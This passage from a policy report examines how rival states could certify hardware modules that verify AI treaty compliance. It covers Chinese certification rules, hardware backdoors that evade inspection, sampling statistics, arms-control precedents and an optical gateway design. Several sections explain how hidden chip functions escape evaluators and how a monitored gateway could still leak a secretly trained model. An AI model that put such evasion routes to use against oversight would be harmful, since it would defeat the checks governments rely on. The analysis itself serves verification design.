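The American company would have to add the Chinese algorithms SM2 and SM3 and use a source of random numbers that passes the Chinese tests. Fu and colleagues anonymously asked regulators and testing bodies what would happen to a product without Chinese algorithms, and were told that it might well fail certification, though the result would depend on the technical assessment. A treaty module would probably contain both countries' algorithms anyway.

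The Cryptography Law bars officials from demanding source code from makers, laboratories or certification bodies, but it does not stop a laboratory from asking the maker for design information as part of a test. GM/T 0039 provides for the maker to submit documents, and its list of abbreviations includes hardware description languages, which are used to write circuit designs. A foreign maker should therefore expect the laboratory to see how its module works.

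With an open design, the maker gives up less by doing this, because anyone can already read the circuits. It would still have secrets, such as its manufacturing methods and any faults the laboratory found. Chinese laboratories must keep trade secrets and state secrets confidential, so they might not be able to send a full report to the US government. But they must report regularly on their testing work to the State Cryptography Administration, and Chinese rules require suppliers to report vulnerabilities to the Chinese government. A treaty would need to change this imbalance explicitly.

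Certification bodies inspect production to check whether the maker can produce and support the product consistently. GM/T 0066 is the guide to building that capability. For verification modules, this inspection is a strength of the Chinese scheme, because laboratory tests cover only samples. But an American company would have to admit Chinese inspectors to its factory, and American export controls might limit what it could show them.

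Foreign suppliers face a decision about whether to set up a Chinese company. Norton Rose Fulbright's *China passes new cryptography law* explains that Chinese authorities must treat foreign-invested enterprises equally and may not force them to transfer cryptographic technology. These are businesses in China with foreign capital, so the protection may not cover a factory in California with no Chinese subsidiary. It is also unclear whether such a factory could apply for certification directly.

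A subsidiary in China would also help with government sales. In June 2026 China barred government purchases of products from 46 American companies but exempted US-invested firms operating in China, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *China bars govt purchases of products from 46 US firms*. If the American supplier were one of the 46, the government could not buy its imported modules even if they were certified.

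China requires import licences for listed products that encrypt data and affect national security or the public interest. The link-hashing module does not need to encrypt anything, so it might not need a licence. A guarantee processor that sends confidential messages to other processors is more likely to need one. The importer must submit the contract, a technical description, and proof of who will use the product and why. Officials then have 45 working days to decide.

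Chinese export controls can also cover products that do not encrypt, so a Chinese supplier might need a licence to send the same link-hashing module to an American data centre. Applications for exports with a major effect on national security or foreign policy go to the State Council, which has no deadline for a decision. A treaty should set deadlines for both imports and exports. Without them, a state could delay the monitoring of its own data centres by holding foreign modules at customs.

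An operator of critical infrastructure must submit a purchase of network equipment containing cryptography for a national security review if the purchase might affect national security. A foreign device that reports on a Chinese data centre to a rival state would be an obvious candidate. The supplier could lose the sale at this stage even if it met every technical requirement.

### Has any foreign company succeeded?

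There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a foreign company holding a Chinese commercial cryptography certificate. The official notices and legal guides describe the scheme but name no foreign holder. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a company could obtain a certificate without advertising it, and a certificate held by a local subsidiary might not look foreign.

SESEC says certification is difficult in practice for foreign makers because it has many specifically Chinese requirements. Commercial incentives may also partly explain their absence. A foreign company whose customers do not ask for a certificate has little reason to redesign its product around Chinese algorithms.

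By contrast, several Chinese companies have taken products through the American scheme, FIPS 140 validation, although American officials control the laboratories. If a treaty relied on the Chinese scheme, the two governments would need to show early on that a foreign module could pass it. They could run a trial in which an American supplier submitted an ordinary signing device before anyone had built a verification module.

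Foreign laboratories have also had little part in the scheme. Around 2020, it had one certification body and four testing bodies, none with foreign investment, according to Steptoe's *The New Chinese Encryption Regime*. Under the State Cryptography Administration's *Measures for Commercial Cryptography Testing Bodies* (2023), a foreign-invested company may apply if it meets the ordinary conditions and China's foreign-investment rules. It must have existed for at least two years and worked in security testing for at least one. A laboratory founded in January 2027 could therefore not qualify until January 2029 unless the regulator made an exception.

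### The best Chinese scheme for a verification module

Commercial cryptography certification looks like the best starting point. Its laboratories already examine keys, casings and random numbers against a standard close to the international one, and its certification bodies check production as well as samples. Regulators can add a product type with its own functional standard, so the scheme could cover the accuracy of a module's measurements without a new law.

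The evaluation centre has an advantage in attack testing because it already works with Common Criteria. But the United States would find it very hard to accept the centre as the Chinese certifier because of its reported intelligence links. A commercial cryptography laboratory could instead learn to score attacks on the module using the Common Criteria points system.

The critical-equipment scheme would mostly add a legal hurdle. Its standards cover general network security, so neither side would learn much from them about how well a module could resist a government. The "secure and reliable" list is even less suitable, because it is meant to guide the state towards domestic products, and all nine AI chips on it come from Chinese designers. It does indicate which accelerators a module would have to work with in Chinese government data centres.

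Even under the best of these schemes, the State Cryptography Administration would approve the algorithms and the laboratories, and receive reports on the laboratories' work. The regulations also put commercial cryptography under the leadership of the Communist Party. The United States would object to these arrangements for the same reason China would object to NIST's control over FIPS 140-3 laboratories. China could offer the scheme as its half of a joint system, with American observers at the tests and full reports to both governments. The United States would be unlikely to accept the scheme's certificates on any other terms.

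## What a certificate cannot show a distrustful state

If the United States and China agreed to accept each other's certificates in full, each would have good evidence that the other's modules conformed to the specification and some evidence that they resisted attack. Neither would have much evidence that the modules contained no hidden functions.

Proving that a system contains no backdoor is an old problem in computer security. Writing in 2004 about the deliberate subversion of computer systems, Anderson, Irvine and Schell called "proving the absence of a malicious artifice" the most fundamental aspect of security. A laboratory can prove that a backdoor exists by finding it, but to prove that there is none, it would have to show that it had looked everywhere and would have recognised any backdoor it came across.

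### Why evaluators can miss a hidden function

From EAL4 upwards, evaluators inspect source code or circuit designs provided by the supplier, but a dishonest supplier could hand over a clean version and sell a different one. Evaluators can often detect this in software by compiling the code themselves and checking that the result matches the software in the module bit for bit, but they have no equally simple check for a chip.

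A hidden function can look like an ordinary mistake, such as a missing check on the length of a message, so even a reviewer who has the true design and notices the flaw will not know whether somebody put it there on purpose. The mathematical description at EAL7 makes such mistakes much harder to overlook, but it covers only the design, and the factory may have made something else.

Evaluators visit development sites to check whether the supplier protects its designs from outsiders and careless employees. A supplier that was adding a backdoor on its government's orders could easily pass such a visit, because its security might be excellent.

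### Certified products that turned out to be flawed

In 2017 researchers led by Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found a flaw in how security chips from the German company Infineon created keys for RSA, a common method of signing and encrypting data. Many of the chips held Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+, so evaluators had studied the design and attacked the hardware. The keys worked, and any test of signing or encryption gave the right answer. But the chips chose the prime numbers behind each key from far too small a set, so an attacker with enough computing power could work out a private key from the public one. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 identity cards.

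NinjaLab, a French security company, reported a different weakness in Infineon chips in 2024. The duration of one step in creating a signature varied slightly with secret values, so someone with physical access and good measuring equipment could recover the key. Evaluators look for this kind of leak, but by NinjaLab's count they had missed it for 14 years, in about 80 evaluations at the highest levels.

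Both flaws appear to have been honest mistakes. Infineon had strong commercial reasons to avoid them, and the laboratories specialised in this type of chip. A skilled designer who wanted to hide a flaw could presumably conceal it at least as well. If the RSA flaw had turned up in a treaty module, the other state would have had to decide whether it was a mistake or a backdoor, and it could not have determined this from the evaluation report.

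### From the design to the finished chip

Most companies that design chips do not manufacture them. The designer writes a description of the circuit, often including ready-made blocks from other firms. Software turns the description into a layout showing the position of every transistor and wire. A factory, called a foundry, prints the layout onto silicon, and another company may put the chip into its package. Somebody could add a hidden function at any of these stages.

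*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the threats from design to manufacturing and the available countermeasures, and concludes that no single technique gives sufficient protection. The table gives a simplified explanation.

| Stage | Possible change | Main check | Limit of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A block from another firm contains a hidden function | Review the circuit design | Reviewers may miss it or take it for a mistake |
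| Layout | Somebody swaps one small circuit for another | Photograph finished chips and compare them with the layout | Some circuits look alike |
| Fabrication | The foundry alters the chemical make-up of a few transistors | Use imaging that reveals chemical differences | Covering a whole chip is slow and expensive |
| Packaging | Somebody substitutes a different chip | Open the package | The inspection may destroy the unit |

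Photographing chips is the most direct of these checks. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) studied electron-microscope images of four chips from successive generations of manufacturing, from 90 nanometres down to 28. Designers assemble such chips from a library of standard cells, each of which performs a simple logical operation. All four libraries contained pairs of cells that perform different operations but look the same from the back of the chip. Most of these pairs were a cell and its logical opposite.

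The problem was worst in the 28-nanometre library. It came mainly from the cells themselves, so sharper images of the same kind would not solve it. To show that it mattered, Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for Ibex, the small open-source processor in OpenTitan. An inspector who compared such images with the published design would have seen no difference. An open design is therefore only a partial defence, because few people can tell whether a chip follows it.

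Their results also suggest that a designer can identify the look-alike cells in advance and leave them out, which makes the chip only slightly larger or slower. A treaty specification could require this, and a laboratory could test it by searching the layout for forbidden cells. Inspection would then work much better against swapped cells, since the new comparison method caught every altered cell that earlier researchers had planted in the four chips. However, Dorschel and colleagues assume that the original design contained nothing malicious and that the foundry did not alter its manufacturing process, and a state could not safely assume either about its rival.

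Commercial security also tends to assume that the companies in a supply chain will not all conspire. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) rates the severity of hidden-hardware threats from adversaries who collude. Rival states should start by assuming collusion, because a government could order every company on its territory to cooperate and keep quiet.

Governments have developed ways to buy chips that they themselves trust. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has supported split manufacturing, in which one foundry makes the transistors and another adds the wiring, so that the first never sees the complete circuit. The US defence department also accredits trusted suppliers. *Trusted Chips*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 82 of them in early 2024, 16 of them accredited for foundry services. Accreditation helps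 the Pentagon, but it would probably make a foundry less acceptable to China.

Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several techniques and applying the strictest checks to the most critical chips, which would surely include those in a treaty module. They also suggest having neutral third parties verify manufacturing. That might work for companies that only want to protect trade secrets, but the United States and China would again have to find a neutral institution that both would trust.

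A small, separate module would at least give inspectors less to check. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that hardware security is especially difficult when the same chip both runs AI workloads and verifies them. Tightening its security might mean delaying or replacing the whole AI chip. Separate verification hardware lets designers keep the security-critical part simple.

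### From the tested sample to the delivered batch

Even a perfect laboratory inspection covers only the units inspected. A supplier could submit honest modules for certification and then ship altered ones, or someone could alter some on the way to the data centre. Inspectors therefore need to dismantle a sample of the delivered units. This usually destroys the chips, so they cannot inspect every unit.

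Let *p* be the share of altered units in the batch, and *d* the chance that inspectors recognise an altered unit when they examine one. Each randomly chosen unit then exposes the cheating with probability *pd*. The chance that it does not is 1 − *pd*, and the chance that *n* units in a row do not is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one detection is therefore:

1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

If 1% of units are altered and inspectors never miss an alteration, they must inspect 299 units for a 95% chance of finding one. If they recognise only one alteration in five, they must inspect 1,497.

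| Share of units altered (*p*) | *d* = 100% | *d* = 20% | *d* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 149 | No sample is enough |
| 1% | 299 | 1,497 | No sample is enough |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14,978 | No sample is enough |

These figures assume that the batch is large and that neither state can influence which modules are selected. In a data centre with 1,000 modules, ten of them altered, inspectors who detect every altered module they examine would need to destroy 258 units, slightly fewer than in a large batch but still about a quarter of the modules.

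Sampling helps the verifier more than the prover. A prover that wanted to hide a large training run would need many modules to send false reports, so *p* would be high and a few dozen inspections might expose it. The prover, however, worries that a module is leaking its secrets, and one altered module in the right place could be enough to do that. Inspectors would have to dismantle 950 of 1,000 modules to have a 95% chance of finding a single altered one.

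The value of *d* is harder to establish than that of *p*, because it depends on the alteration as well as the equipment. The same microscope might recognise every instance of one swapped cell and none of another, and whoever makes the alteration chooses which to use. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a post on an online technical forum, suggests registering some deliberately modified chips alongside the ordinary ones before a random shuffle, then testing whether inspectors can find them without knowing which they are. If the inspectors found all of 14 planted chips, the states could say with 95% confidence that *d* was at least 80% for alterations of that kind, but they would have learned nothing about other kinds.

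Inspectors can also flag honest chips by mistake. If this happened with one honest chip in 1,000, an inspection of 299 honest chips would have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The states would need to agree on a second examination before either accused the other of cheating.

Sampling gives no protection against a flaw in the common design. Every unit contains the flaw, so *p* is 100%, but inspectors who compare chips with the design will find that they match. For this flaw, *d* is therefore zero, even if the inspectors are excellent at finding manufacturing changes. The states would have to rely on their own experts' review of the design.

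### What nuclear arms control has learned

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. Radiation measurements could confirm that a container holds a real warhead, but they could also reveal how the warhead works. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* traces the usual solution, the information barrier, to the early 1990s. This device takes the full measurement but displays only a simple result, such as pass or fail. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the result is genuine.

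Arms-control specialists use two processes to establish trust in verification equipment, and they call only one of them "certification". *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, which Brotz wrote for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, defines certification as the process that assures the host that the equipment is safe in its facility and will not reveal information outside the agreement. The other process, authentication, assures the inspector that the equipment gives correct and complete results. Tolk (2007), also of Sandia, drew much the same distinction for a Norwegian study group.

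In AI treaty verification, the host is the prover and the inspector is the verifier. Common Criteria certification does not distinguish between them, because one body issues a single certificate for all buyers. The prover and the verifier would each need to do their own checks, even if they shared a laboratory report.

The two processes conflict because both parties want to handle the equipment last. The host could use that chance to falsify results, and the inspector could add a transmitter. Buying an ordinary commercial device does not avoid the problem, because Brotz counts it as the host's equipment if the host buys it and has it ready before the inspectors arrive.

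MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a procedure that could satisfy both:

1. The two parties develop the equipment together.
2. The host examines several identical copies and certifies them.
3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the visit and at least one to take home. The rest stay under joint seal as spares.
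4. The inspectors examine the hardware of the copies they took home.
5. Both parties test the copy they are going to use.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The first two steps assure the host. The inspectors gain confidence from the joint development, the random choice, the examination at home and the joint test. A host that altered one copy could not know whether the inspectors would use it, take it apart or leave it in storage. If the host altered every copy, any copy the inspectors took home would be altered, but they would still have to recognise the alteration.

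Britain and Norway tried joint development when they set out to build an information barrier together. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* explains that they used radioactive cobalt-60 in place of weapons material so that they could discuss the technical problems freely. They also staged mock inspections in 2009, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed country dismantling a weapon and Britain playing a country without nuclear weapons, and swapped roles the following year. The teams produced working prototypes of the barrier. Joint design gave both countries a common reference, but each still needed a way to check that the finished units followed it.

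Russia and the United States, which trusted each other much less, also worked on such equipment. In 2009 a Russian weapons laboratory demonstrated to American specialists a system it had built, which measured plutonium behind an information barrier and showed the results as coloured lights. Rivals can therefore cooperate on the engineering, but no treaty has used the system.

The equipment used under actual treaties has stayed much simpler. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors could use neutron detectors, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. They checked the detectors by holding them near a known radioactive source, and did little to test their software for tampering. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failures in the strongest verification systems. Those systems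 succeeded mostly with declarations, satellites, visits and basic measurements, so their record provides little evidence about whether rivals can trust a complex electronic device. Baker thinks AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification, but only after researchers develop secure and private ways to check the hardware.

Progress on that problem has been slow. Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, look back on 30 years of research and still describe assuring both parties at once as a challenge, which programmable parts make harder. Brotz proposes comparing the output of every development step with the trusted output of the step before. The circuit diagram is checked against an agreed list of functions, the board layout against the circuit diagram, and so on. Each comparison must show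 that the agreed functions, and no others, are present. Brotz acknowledges that many of the necessary comparison tools are still research projects or do not exist.

Some researchers have tried to use fewer electronics instead. The vintage information barrier uses the 6502, a 1975 processor with only a few thousand transistors. The processor's designers are very unlikely to have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later, and inspectors can examine its large features much more easily than those of a modern chip. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, went further and compared objects without electronics, using neutron detectors that could confirm two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

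An AI verification module cannot be quite as simple as a 1975 processor, which could not hash 100 gigabytes a second. But it may be possible to limit the parts that both states must trust to something as simple as glass.

### Doing without a processor that both sides trust

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites the findings of Ilhan and colleagues as a reason to stop looking for a chip that both states can trust. In the paper's design, each state relies on its own processors and uses simple optical parts to watch what the other's processors do.

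Their Secure Gateway Device sits on the connection between a data centre and the outside world, where it hashes everything that enters or leaves. The same principle could apply to the link-hashing module. The gateway works roughly as follows:

1. Data reaches the gateway in packets. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's address information that a sender could choose freely, and sends the packets on at fixed times. This leaves the prover fewer places to hide a message.
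2. A processor that the verifier relies on hashes the contents and sends the hashes out through an optical fibre.
3. A passive splitter on the fibre gives the prover a copy of the light. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own record of the traffic. If the two sets match, the prover knows that the hashes contain nothing extra.
4. A device that the prover relies on retransmits the hashes on its own schedule, so that the verifier's processor cannot send a hidden message in their timing.
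5. A second splitter lets the verifier's processor check that the prover's device did not change them.

The gateway needs random numbers for the first step, and either state could hide a message in numbers it chose alone. Each therefore chooses a number and sends the other a commitment, which fixes the choice without revealing it. They then reveal both numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. If one state chooses 1011 and the other 0110, the result is 1101. The result is unpredictable if at least one state chose at random.

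As with the link-hashing module, the prover must later produce the data behind any hashes the verifier picks. The sampling formula also applies, but checking a record does not destroy hardware. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting in 0.1% of records.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extends the idea to the analysis of those records. The prover and the verifier each run the analysis on their own computers inside the prover's building. The system releases a verdict only if the two results match, and a mismatch leads to an investigation.

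Both states still have to trust the optical parts, the equipment enclosures and the guards. The simplest splitter is made of fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. One-way optical links are more complicated but also contain no logic that could hide a program. For a closer look, inspectors could replace a part with a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

*A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* notes that states have relied on data from their own satellites and ground stations whenever possible. The gateway would similarly let the verifier rely on its own equipment, but inside the prover's building.

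Nobody has yet tested the complete gateway. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits. Cankaya and colleagues expect existing reprogrammable chips to be fast enough, since stock exchanges and military networks already use similar equipment. They think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. For a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, they estimate that the hard drives to store a year of outgoing traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

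### Objections and remaining needs

The design makes many hidden functions useless. A backdoor in the verifier's processor could copy the prover's data, but it would have no unobserved way to send the data out. This works only if the monitored fibre is the only way for data to leave the building. Cankaya and colleagues rely on physical security to ensure this, so guards and building inspections would have to provide some of the assurance that chip inspection provides in other designs.

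Some information could also leave through the gateway. AI systems do not always produce the same output twice, and the verifier cannot fully check the part that varies. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, this could let about 40 megabits a second out of a cluster with 200,000 accelerators, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect more repeatable computation to reduce the figure. Until it does, the gateway would be a weak safeguard against a prover trying to smuggle out a secretly trained model.

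Each state also needs processors it can trust on its own. Cankaya concedes that even this is difficult, and that national security agencies take years to secure a supply of such chips. The United States and China both manufacture chips, but most other countries that might join an agreement could not, and would have to choose an ally's product or combine devices from several suppliers. Cankaya and colleagues prefer reprogrammable chips partly because a saboteur at the factory would not know what circuit the buyer would load.

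Even if the states never share a processor, they need a common specification, because their devices must divide the traffic in the same way, just as link-hashing modules from different suppliers must. The size of each division also matters. If a hash covered only one word of an AI system's answer, the verifier could hash every word in the vocabulary and look for a match. If it covered a month of traffic, the prover would have to reproduce the whole month to answer one question. Cankaya and colleagues do not set out a certification procedure, so the tests below are only illustrations.

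| Subject | What the states must agree on | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing | Which parts of each packet count, and how many packets go into a hash | Send identical traffic to both states' devices and compare every hash |
| Packet changes | Which address fields the gateway overwrites, and how it uses the shared random numbers | Compare the outgoing packets with those from a reference program |
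| Timing | When packets and hashes leave | Measure departure times on idle and busy links |
| Optical parts | How much light each side receives, and how little may travel backwards | Measure the light, then open random samples |
| Faults | How many mismatches are normal, and who investigates the rest | Run honest devices for several months and count the mismatches |

The limit for faults needs particular care. A gateway that produced a million hashes a second and made one error in a trillion would cause a mismatch about every 12 days. The agreement would soon collapse if the states treated every mismatch as cheating, but if they dismissed them all, a cheat could pass off a violation as a malfunction. Cankaya also points out that the verifier's device could leak a single bit through a deliberate failure, which is another reason to limit the number of faults.

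Ordinary test laboratories could do most of the tasks in the table, because they involve comparing devices with a specification. The laboratories would not have to prove that either state's processor was free of backdoors, and each state could choose its own supplier. The laboratories would still have to attack the enclosures and inspect the optical parts.

The same approach would not work for every kind of module. The prover can check a hash after the fact, but if a hidden function in flexHEG's licence mechanism shut down thousands of chips during a crisis, the prover would notice immediately and still be too late to prevent the damage. The gateway carries a milder form of this risk, because all the data centre's outside traffic passes through it and a failure could cut the connection. A module that only receives a copy of the light from a splitter cannot interrupt anything, so it would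 be the easiest kind for a distrustful prover to accept.

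## Where rival states already accept each other's testing

Even a data centre with an optical gateway would need test laboratories. The United States would have to decide whether to believe a Chinese laboratory's results, and China would have to decide whether to believe an American laboratory's. The two countries already make such decisions about nerve agents, nuclear explosions, bank cards, consumer electronics and aircraft. Chemical weapons and nuclear testing are the most useful precedents for an AI treaty, because in both, a government may badly want the test to give the wrong result.

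### Chemical weapons laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks whether states keep to the Chemical Weapons Convention. When its inspectors bring back soil or water samples that may contain a banned substance, the OPCW can send the samples to laboratories that its Director-General has designated in member states. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 such laboratories in 24 countries.

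The two Chinese laboratories chosen by the OPCW belong to the Research Institute of Chemical Defence and the Academy of Military Medical Sciences. The American ones are the Forensic Analytical Laboratory at the army's Chemical Biological Center and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which also designs nuclear weapons. Russia has two, and Iran has one. Several of these laboratories work for armed forces, so the OPCW does not choose them for their neutrality.

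To be designated, a laboratory must meet three conditions:

- It holds accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 or an equivalent standard for analysing chemical warfare agents.
- It has taken part in at least three of the last five official OPCW proficiency tests.
- Its three most recent results are three A's, or two A's and a B.

A designated laboratory normally has to take another test every calendar year. In March 2026 both Chinese laboratories and the American army's had three A's in a row. Livermore had a B and two A's, and would have lost its good standing if either A had been a B.

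Laboratories in different countries help the OPCW with the tests. For the 58th test, a South Korean defence laboratory helped prepare the samples and a Spanish one helped evaluate the answers, according to OPCW (2026). Atas (2026) explains that each participant receives two sets, each with a sample, a blank and a control. The blank is the same material without the added chemicals, so it exposes a laboratory that reports substances that are not there. Staff have 15 days from opening the samples to report their results, according to a British government scientist in WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*.

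OPCW (2024) counted one suspended laboratory among 30, and by March 2026 four of 29 were suspended. A laboratory receives no real samples while it is suspended. Four laboratories, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, had recent grades that broke the rule. Three of those countries are American allies, which makes it harder to argue that the tests favour one side.

Good grades show that a laboratory can find a nerve agent, but not that it would report one against its government's wishes. The Convention therefore requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample taken off-site. The OPCW also keeps secret which laboratories it uses in each case, as its *Designated Laboratories* explains.

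A dispute in 2018 tested this procedure. After somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Russia's foreign minister then announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different substance, called BZ. The OPCW replied that it had put a chemical used to make BZ in a control sample to check the laboratories' work. The procedure settled what was in the samples, but Russia still rejected Britain's accusation that it was responsible.

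Verification modules would be harder to test this way. The OPCW can hide where a vial of soil came from, but a laboratory would probably recognise a module as soon as it opened the casing. Chemists can also compare a suspected nerve agent with reference data, but no such data exist for a backdoor that nobody has seen before.

### Nuclear test monitoring stations

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, has been building the monitoring network anyway, and both countries host stations. The CTBTO says the full network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations monitor the ground, the oceans and the air for vibrations from explosions, and sample the air for radioactive particles.

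Like a verification module, a monitoring station sits on the territory of the state it monitors, and that state's own people run it. According to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System*, a contractor, usually chosen through an international tender, builds the station. The CTBTO reviews the work and certifies the station once its equipment meets the common specification and its data arrive on time. A local institution then operates it. Under the agreements described in CTBTO's *Facility Agreements*, the host state also undertakes to test and maintain the station and to send its data to Vienna.

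The host therefore does much of the routine work but does not certify itself. Other states can analyse the recordings themselves, so they don't have to accept the host's interpretation of the data.

Each station attaches a digital signature to its data, and devices on the equipment enclosures detect tampering. A valid signature does not show that the sensor recorded what it was meant to measure, and the same is true for a verification module. A host might play false vibrations into the ground beside a seismometer, and the station would sign an accurate record of them.

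Stations in other countries are the main protection against this. Seismic waves from an underground explosion cross borders, so a host would have to distort the readings at many stations at once, most of them outside its control. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, although North Korea hosts no station.

The CTBTO did not certify a Chinese station until December 2016, 20 years after the treaty opened for signature. Four more followed within a year, bringing the total to five of the 12 planned (CTBTO, *Four more IMS stations certified in China*, 2017). The network also has a certified seismic station 45 kilometres from Tehran (CTBTO, *Six more IMS stations certified*), so states with very poor relations can meet the same technical specification.

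Verification modules would not have this overlapping coverage, because training an AI model produces nothing like the seismic waves that neighbouring countries can record. Satellites can see a data centre and its cooling equipment, and electricity records suggest how heavily it is being used, but neither shows what the chips are computing. Outside checks on a module that reported false data would therefore be much weaker than those on a seismometer.

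### Payment chips

EMVCo maintains the specifications that let a bank card from one country work in a shop terminal in another. Six card networks own it: American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa. UnionPay, the Chinese network, joined in 2013 (EMVCo, *Engaging the Industry*, 2024). Each owner appoints two members of the board of managers (EMVCo, *Organisation Structure*), so the four American networks have eight of the 12 seats and UnionPay has two.

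EMVCo writes the specifications, runs certification programmes for suppliers and accredits the laboratories that test their products, according to *EMVCo* by Betaalvereniging, the Dutch payments association. In a security evaluation, a recognised laboratory examines the chip and tries to defeat its security. SGS, a testing company describing its own work in *EMVCo Security Evaluation Services*, says the process is faster than some alternatives because it puts more emphasis on the product's security and life cycle and less on formal documents. EMVCo keeps public lists of the laboratories it recognises and the products they have evaluated.

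The owners do not seem to rely on these evaluations for everything. SGS lists separate recognition from Mastercard and Visa, which suggests that individual networks set some of their own requirements.

Of the five arrangements, this one involves the product most like a verification module. A payment chip holds secret keys, is held by people who may want to attack it, and has to behave the same way whoever made it. EMVCo is also encouraging evidence that a Chinese organisation and its American competitors can own a security specification together, since UnionPay has remained an owner through years of trade disputes and restrictions on chip sales.

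Payment networks' interests are much better aligned than those of two governments under an AI treaty, though. If a payment chip has a flaw, criminals steal money, customers complain, and banks in every network want it fixed. UnionPay would gain nothing by approving a weak chip for its own cards. But if a verification module undercounted a secret training run, the prover would benefit, and no customer would notice the error.

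China might also object to the division of seats. A Chinese company that wants its bank cards to work abroad can accept two votes in 12, but the Chinese government would presumably want a larger share of the votes on a treaty module.

### Laboratory accreditation

Accreditation bodies also recognise one another. For 25 years they did so mainly through the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). On 1 January 2026 a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), took over the work of ILAC and of a similar forum for certification bodies (Global ACI, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations*, 2026). It replaced their recognition arrangements with its own on the same day (*Global ACI FAQs*, from the American accreditor A2LA, 2026).

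Chinese and American bodies have taken part from the start. ILAC's signatory list shows that China's national accreditor, CNAS, joined for testing and calibration on 2 November 2000, the same day as the American accreditors A2LA and NVLAP. NVLAP accredits the laboratories for FIPS 140-3. Under the new organisation, *International Recognition* confirms that its publisher, the American accreditor ANAB, is a signatory, and JASANZ's *Opening doors to global markets* includes both the United States and China among the economies covered.

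Accreditors from other countries evaluate each signatory before it joins and every four years afterwards, according to *International recognition* by IAAC, the accreditors' group for the Americas. They check whether it meets ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. If it passes, the other signatories consider its accreditations as reliable as their own.

This recognition covers a laboratory's competence. If CNAS accredited a Beijing laboratory to test link-hashing modules, NVLAP would accept that the laboratory had suitable staff, instruments and methods. NVLAP would not be agreeing that any particular module was sound, and no US government agency would have to accept the laboratory's report. Members of the CCRA go further and recognise certificates for individual products.

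Governments often want a mutual recognition agreement with another country before they rely on its laboratories. Canada has no such agreement with China for telecommunications equipment, but ISED's *List of Recognized Accreditation Bodies for Non-MRA Countries* shows that it has approved two American accreditors, A2LA and ANAB, to assess Chinese laboratories.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises electronic devices for sale, used to rely heavily on Chinese laboratories but now excludes them. The FCC says that until 2015 it accepted tests only from laboratories in the United States or in countries with a reciprocal agreement. It then dropped the reciprocity requirement. By 2025, laboratories in China were testing 82% of devices for the American market, and laboratories in the United States about 4%.

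In 2025 the FCC barred laboratories under Chinese government ownership or control. A rule published that August (FCC, 2025) also required every recognised laboratory, certification body and accreditor to disclose anyone holding 5% or more of it. On 29 October 2026 the commissioners voted to exclude, from December 2028, all laboratories in countries that deny reciprocal treatment to American ones, including China. *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, who argued that the laboratories see confidential information months before a product goes on sale and might steal designs or let insecure equipment into the country.

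*US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic* (Chi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reported that Chinese experts called the vote a "non-market" tactic that would raise costs.

The FCC is concerned about what the laboratories' government might tell them to do, not about the quality of their work. They could therefore keep their accreditation, pass every peer evaluation and still lose the American market. The FCC has invited countries to sign reciprocal agreements if they want it to recognise their laboratories, but even with an agreement, its separate rule against government control would exclude many Chinese ones.

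China's two OPCW laboratories would presumably fail that rule, since both belong to state institutions. The United States can tolerate them in chemical weapons work because they receive anonymous samples and at least one other laboratory checks their results. By contrast, a laboratory testing a new phone sees a company's unreleased product, and its report alone may be enough to get the phone approved.

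### Aircraft

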